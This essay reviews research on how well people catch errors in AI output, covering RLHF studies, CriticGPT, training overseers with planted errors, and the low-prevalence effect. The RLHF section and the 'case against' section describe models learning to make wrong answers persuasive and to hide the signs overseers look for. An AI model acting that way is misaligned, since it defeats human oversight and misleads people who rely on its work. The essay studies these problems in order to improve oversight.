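A reader can see an overused word on the page, but can find an error in a summary only by comparing it with the original. A wrong summary may look exactly like a right one to a reader who lacks the original or the expertise to follow it. However, an overseer can often get more evidence by opening the source, running the program or questioning the model, which someone judging a finished photograph usually cannot do.

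### Answers that win approval

Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the chatbot's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. This rewards answers that people approve of, which are sometimes wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to notice. For each question about a long story, one small model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Another small model wrote programs. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own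 tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on human judgments of this task and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

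| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after | All judgments that were wrong, before | All judgments that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but it made their errors much more convincing. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than guessing. Greater leniency cannot explain this result, because an evaluator who approved every answer would have been right about half the time.

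The program evaluators tried at least as hard with the RLHF-trained model as with the original, spending slightly longer and writing slightly more tests. They often began by looking for code that would fail on unusual inputs, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer errors of that kind. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on tests. Some of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test.

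Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that mistakes in the training code inflated these results. The code cut the stories so short that at least 86% of the questions became unanswerable, according to a check with GPT-4o, and it never gave the reward models the stories. A model trained this way can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

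Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, yet that pattern did not return, so the cuts alone may not explain the original result. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

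Given their criticism, the experiment is a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, although they agree that the risk is real. It is still informative about a harder case, where the source of the reward cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. An overseer who cannot check a system's work is in much the same position as a reward model that has not seen the story. The evaluators approved most of the wrong answers they saw, but they had only three minutes, which is too short to read a story of several thousand words, and more time might have helped.

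### Reviewers, critics and assistants

Professional reviewers with more time also miss many errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared paid code reviewers with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out errors. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

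McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so that the errors would be known in advance. They also asked the contractors to make sure that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the reviewers' shorter comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge, for instance about particular software libraries. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false reports than it did.

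This kind of assistance can replace one problem with another, because overseers then have to judge when to believe the assistant. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People answered alone first, then questioned GPT-3.5. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and its initial answers were correct for three of each person's four questions. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation. They would have scored 75% if they had always accepted the model's initial answers.

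Each person had one question that the model initially got wrong, and 72 of the 192 people (38%) answered it correctly. Given the overall score, people must have disagreed with about 18% of the model's correct answers. If disagreement counts as flagging an error, these rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about +0.6, which means people could somewhat tell right answers from wrong ones but leaned strongly towards accepting whatever the model answered. This overstates their ability, because the model itself gave the right answer during the conversation in 20 of the 72 cases. In 40 others, people noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both.

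Some people also saw the model argue for both answers before they questioned it. They did better when the model's initial answer was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. The people who had the model's help seem to have succeeded partly by answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

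How an AI assistant presents its help affects how accurately people judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked factual claims that an AI assistant was unsure about. When the assistant's judgment was correct, showing raters only the evidence it had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When its judgment was wrong, the evidence did no harm: raters scored 64.0% with it and 61.5% without. Help that revealed more of the assistant's own view was more useful when the assistant was right but misled raters when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly found that showing people a model's two most likely answers helped them a lot when the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong.

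Expertise offers some protection against an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring with an AI's suggested labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the public 75.5%. At that rate, tutors are not safe overseers, even on questions within their own profession.

These experiments are small compared with the amount of work that AI systems now produce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols for supervising stronger models in production. It also reports no known research on how people could keep up when AI systems write the code and run the experiments in AI research.

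### Practice at finding errors

To test whether feedback can train overseers, an experimenter would have people judge many outputs, tell half of the people the right answer after each judgment, and then test everyone on new outputs without feedback. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to this design but had no group without feedback.

Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to carry out six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a "silent" defect but passed the checks. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. After the first three tasks, which included one of each kind, they saw how their solutions had done.

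People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. The researchers followed how far each attempt got.

| Step reached on silent defects | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything beyond the required check | 92% | 91% |
| Tested something relevant to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
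| Fixed the defect, by any route | 28% | 51% |

People checked about as often in both rounds, but their checks were more useful in the second. In one task, the program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a member's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. People also got better at recognising a defect once they had produced evidence of it, doing so in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

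The gain was more than a greater readiness to say "wrong", because suspicion alone cannot fix a refund bug. But practice may have caused some or all of it. The results may also have worked mainly as a warning, since one participant said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap". Each person had learned the outcome of only one silent defect, which is far too little to show what such defects have in common. People probably learned to test the requirements more carefully, which is useful and does not require sensing which code is bad.

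People remained overconfident after seeing their results. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the silent defects they failed to fix, and their average confidence on these tasks hardly fell between rounds. The Czech readers whom Milička and colleagues corrected after every pair lost their tendency to be wrong when certain, but they received many more corrections.

Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, whereas experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern contrasts with Russell and colleagues' study, in which the people who could recognise machine-written articles were frequent users of chatbots. People can learn which words a model tends to use by using it, but they need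 to know the subject to notice its mistakes.

Any boost from seeing a failure may be brief. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Feedback can also teach people how far to trust a model overall. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned the right answer after each piece of advice from a model and, within a few rounds, adjusted their reliance to its accuracy. But someone who knows that a model is right 90% of the time still doesn't know which of its answers to reject. According to the paper, people also mostly ask models about things they don't know, so prompt, clear correction may be unusual outside the laboratory.

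### When flaws are rare

In most of these experiments, at least a quarter of the outputs were flawed, but an overseer of a good system may see far fewer flaws. As an illustration, suppose that 20 outputs in 1,000 are flawed, and that overseers with and without training detect them at the same rates as Rehman and colleagues' trained and untrained participants detected synthetic faces. Nobody knows the actual detection rates for flaws in AI systems' work.

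| Overseer | Flawed outputs caught, of 20 | Sound outputs flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained rates | 12 | 212 | 5% |
| Trained rates | 16 | 361 | 4% |
| Trained d′, but flags only 5% of sound outputs | 6 | 49 | 11% |
| Trained hit rate, with half of all flags correct | 16 | 16 | 50% |

A trained overseer could flag fewer sound outputs by flagging only when more certain of a flaw, but would then miss 14 of the 20 flaws. For half the flags to be correct while the overseer still caught flaws at the trained rate, d′ (a measure of how well a judge tells two categories apart) would have to be about 2.9. The trained judges of faces had a d′ of 1.15.

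Even the rates after training could be useful if a flag led only to a closer check. Checking the 377 flagged outputs would find 16 of the flaws, compared with seven or eight for 377 outputs chosen at random. But this would require a practical way to settle each case, and checking only the flagged outputs would still miss four flaws.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They have found it repeatedly since an influential study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), making targets rarer can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

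Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. Their response criterion (c) shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The shift tended to be larger in small studies, so the true average may be lower. The effect was as large in professionals as in novices.

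The shift was larger when people got feedback on their answer after every trial, probably because they mostly learned that there was nothing to find. So feedback that helps learners when half the items are fake could teach an overseer of a reliable system to stop raising objections. That is sensible for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible, since approving all 1,000 outputs in the example would be right 98% of the time.

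Withholding feedback also has risks. In some experiments, people sorting items into categories without feedback widened a category when its members became rare, to include items they would previously have left out. An overseer might similarly begin to flag harmless outputs. It is uncertain how far any of these results apply to reading code or arguments, because most of the studies concern searching pictures for a known kind of object.

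Inattention also seems to matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

Airports already use a possible remedy. Many countries require screening machines to insert fake images of guns or explosives into scans of real bags and to notify screeners as soon as they detect one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a simple version with students searching for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in a tenth of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms.

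In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more Ts but no more Os, and the reverse was true when every planted target was an O. The more often the researchers planted a target, the more students' detection of it improved. From eye movements and a test without feedback, Becker and colleagues conclude that planting targets works mainly by making people expect those targets and look for their features.

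False alarms may have stayed low because letters on a plain screen are easy to identify once found. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to fix the problem. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms.

### The case for training overseers

One good argument for training overseers is that they miss errors they could find with the information they already have. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training answers that human raters had marked as flawless, and the question and answer alone were enough to find them. Likewise, the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could have found every silent defect by reading the code closely or running the right test.

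Some obstacles are false beliefs, which feedback is good at correcting. Participants in Milička and colleagues' study relied much less on the rule that readable text is human once they saw how often it failed. An overseer may similarly believe that a program is correct if it passes a few simple checks, or that a confident argument with quotations is probably sound. Showing overseers a few dozen cases in which these beliefs fail could help them more than a long list of possible errors.

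Planted errors can supply those cases. A trainer knows where the errors are, can make them as common as learning requires, and can correct people at once. Training would then meet Kahneman and Klein's condition of prompt, clear feedback, which overseers rarely get in daily work. Planting errors in ordinary work could also keep overseers alert and show when their performance slips, as it does at airports.

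Some evidence suggests that lessons from planted errors carry over to natural ones. CriticGPT learned mostly from bugs that contractors had inserted, but it also did well on errors that ChatGPT had made itself. People preferred its critiques of those errors to human critiques 63% of the time. Most of the errors it found in the "flawless" answers were not in code. This shows that the planted bugs had something in common with the natural ones, though a person would have far fewer examples to learn from than the model did.

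### The case against

The most basic objection is that labels are unavailable for the work where overseers most need them. A trainer can grade judgments of ordinary code because someone can check whether the code works. If a system proposes a research plan that nobody can evaluate for years, a trainer can't tell the overseer today whether approving it was a mistake. Practice on easier work may help with harder work, but none of the experiments here tested that.

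The trainer knows that outputs with planted errors are flawed, but has to assume that the others are sound. If one of those has an unnoticed flaw, the trainer will mark an overseer wrong for catching it. This will happen more often as the overseer improves. CriticGPT found errors in answers that raters had called flawless, so such answers are not always safe to use as examples of sound work.

The errors that people plant may also differ from the ones that matter. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the natural errors in their collection. But reviewers had already caught every natural error in that collection, so the comparison leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Contractors can plant only errors they can think of, and a stronger system's worst errors may be of another kind. Training on planted errors might then not help people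 find the others, just as the students who learned to look for a T were no better at finding Os.

An overseer's knowledge of one model's mistakes would also go out of date whenever a new model stopped making them, as happens with readers' knowledge of one chatbot's style.

Training for approval could make this much faster. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 60 of which contain a sign that overseers have learned to recognise. The overseers reject those 60 and approve the other 40. If developers then train the model on these decisions, it learns to avoid the sign. It may still give 100 wrong answers, but if only 10 contain the sign, the same overseers will approve 90. The overseers are as skilled as before, but their skill is now of little use. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model aiming to deceive people.

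The example assumes that the model learns to hide its errors rather than make fewer of them. That depends on which is the easier way to win approval. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the models could seldom earn the reward by being right, and they became more persuasive. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, the model and the reward model both had the full story, and the model became more accurate. Good overseers could therefore improve a system on work that it can do properly and they can check. The danger is greatest when the system can't do the work, the overseers can't check it, or both.

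Developers could make some of the signs last longer by using certain overseers' judgments only to test finished models, never to train them. But developers who kept choosing whichever model passed the test would gradually select for errors that those overseers miss.

### Where a computer can check the work

In some fields, overseers don't need a sense for subtle flaws. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and have a computer check that every step follows from the rules. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter how strange it looks or whether a person could have found it. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should and that the proof relies on no unwanted assumptions, but that usually takes far less work than checking millions of steps.

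Formal checking could also help train people. They could judge proofs written in ordinary language, then see whether a computer verifies a faithful formal version of each one. This would provide reliable labels for difficult work by strong systems, including work with errors that nobody planted.

Programmers can prove some software correct in the same way, but only relative to a written specification. If the specification doesn't mention refunds, a program that ignores them can still be proved correct. Ordinary tests guarantee much less. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, every silent defect passed the automatic checks. Summaries, medical recommendations and plans for experiments usually have no formal statement that a computer could check, so someone still has to judge whether the work is good.
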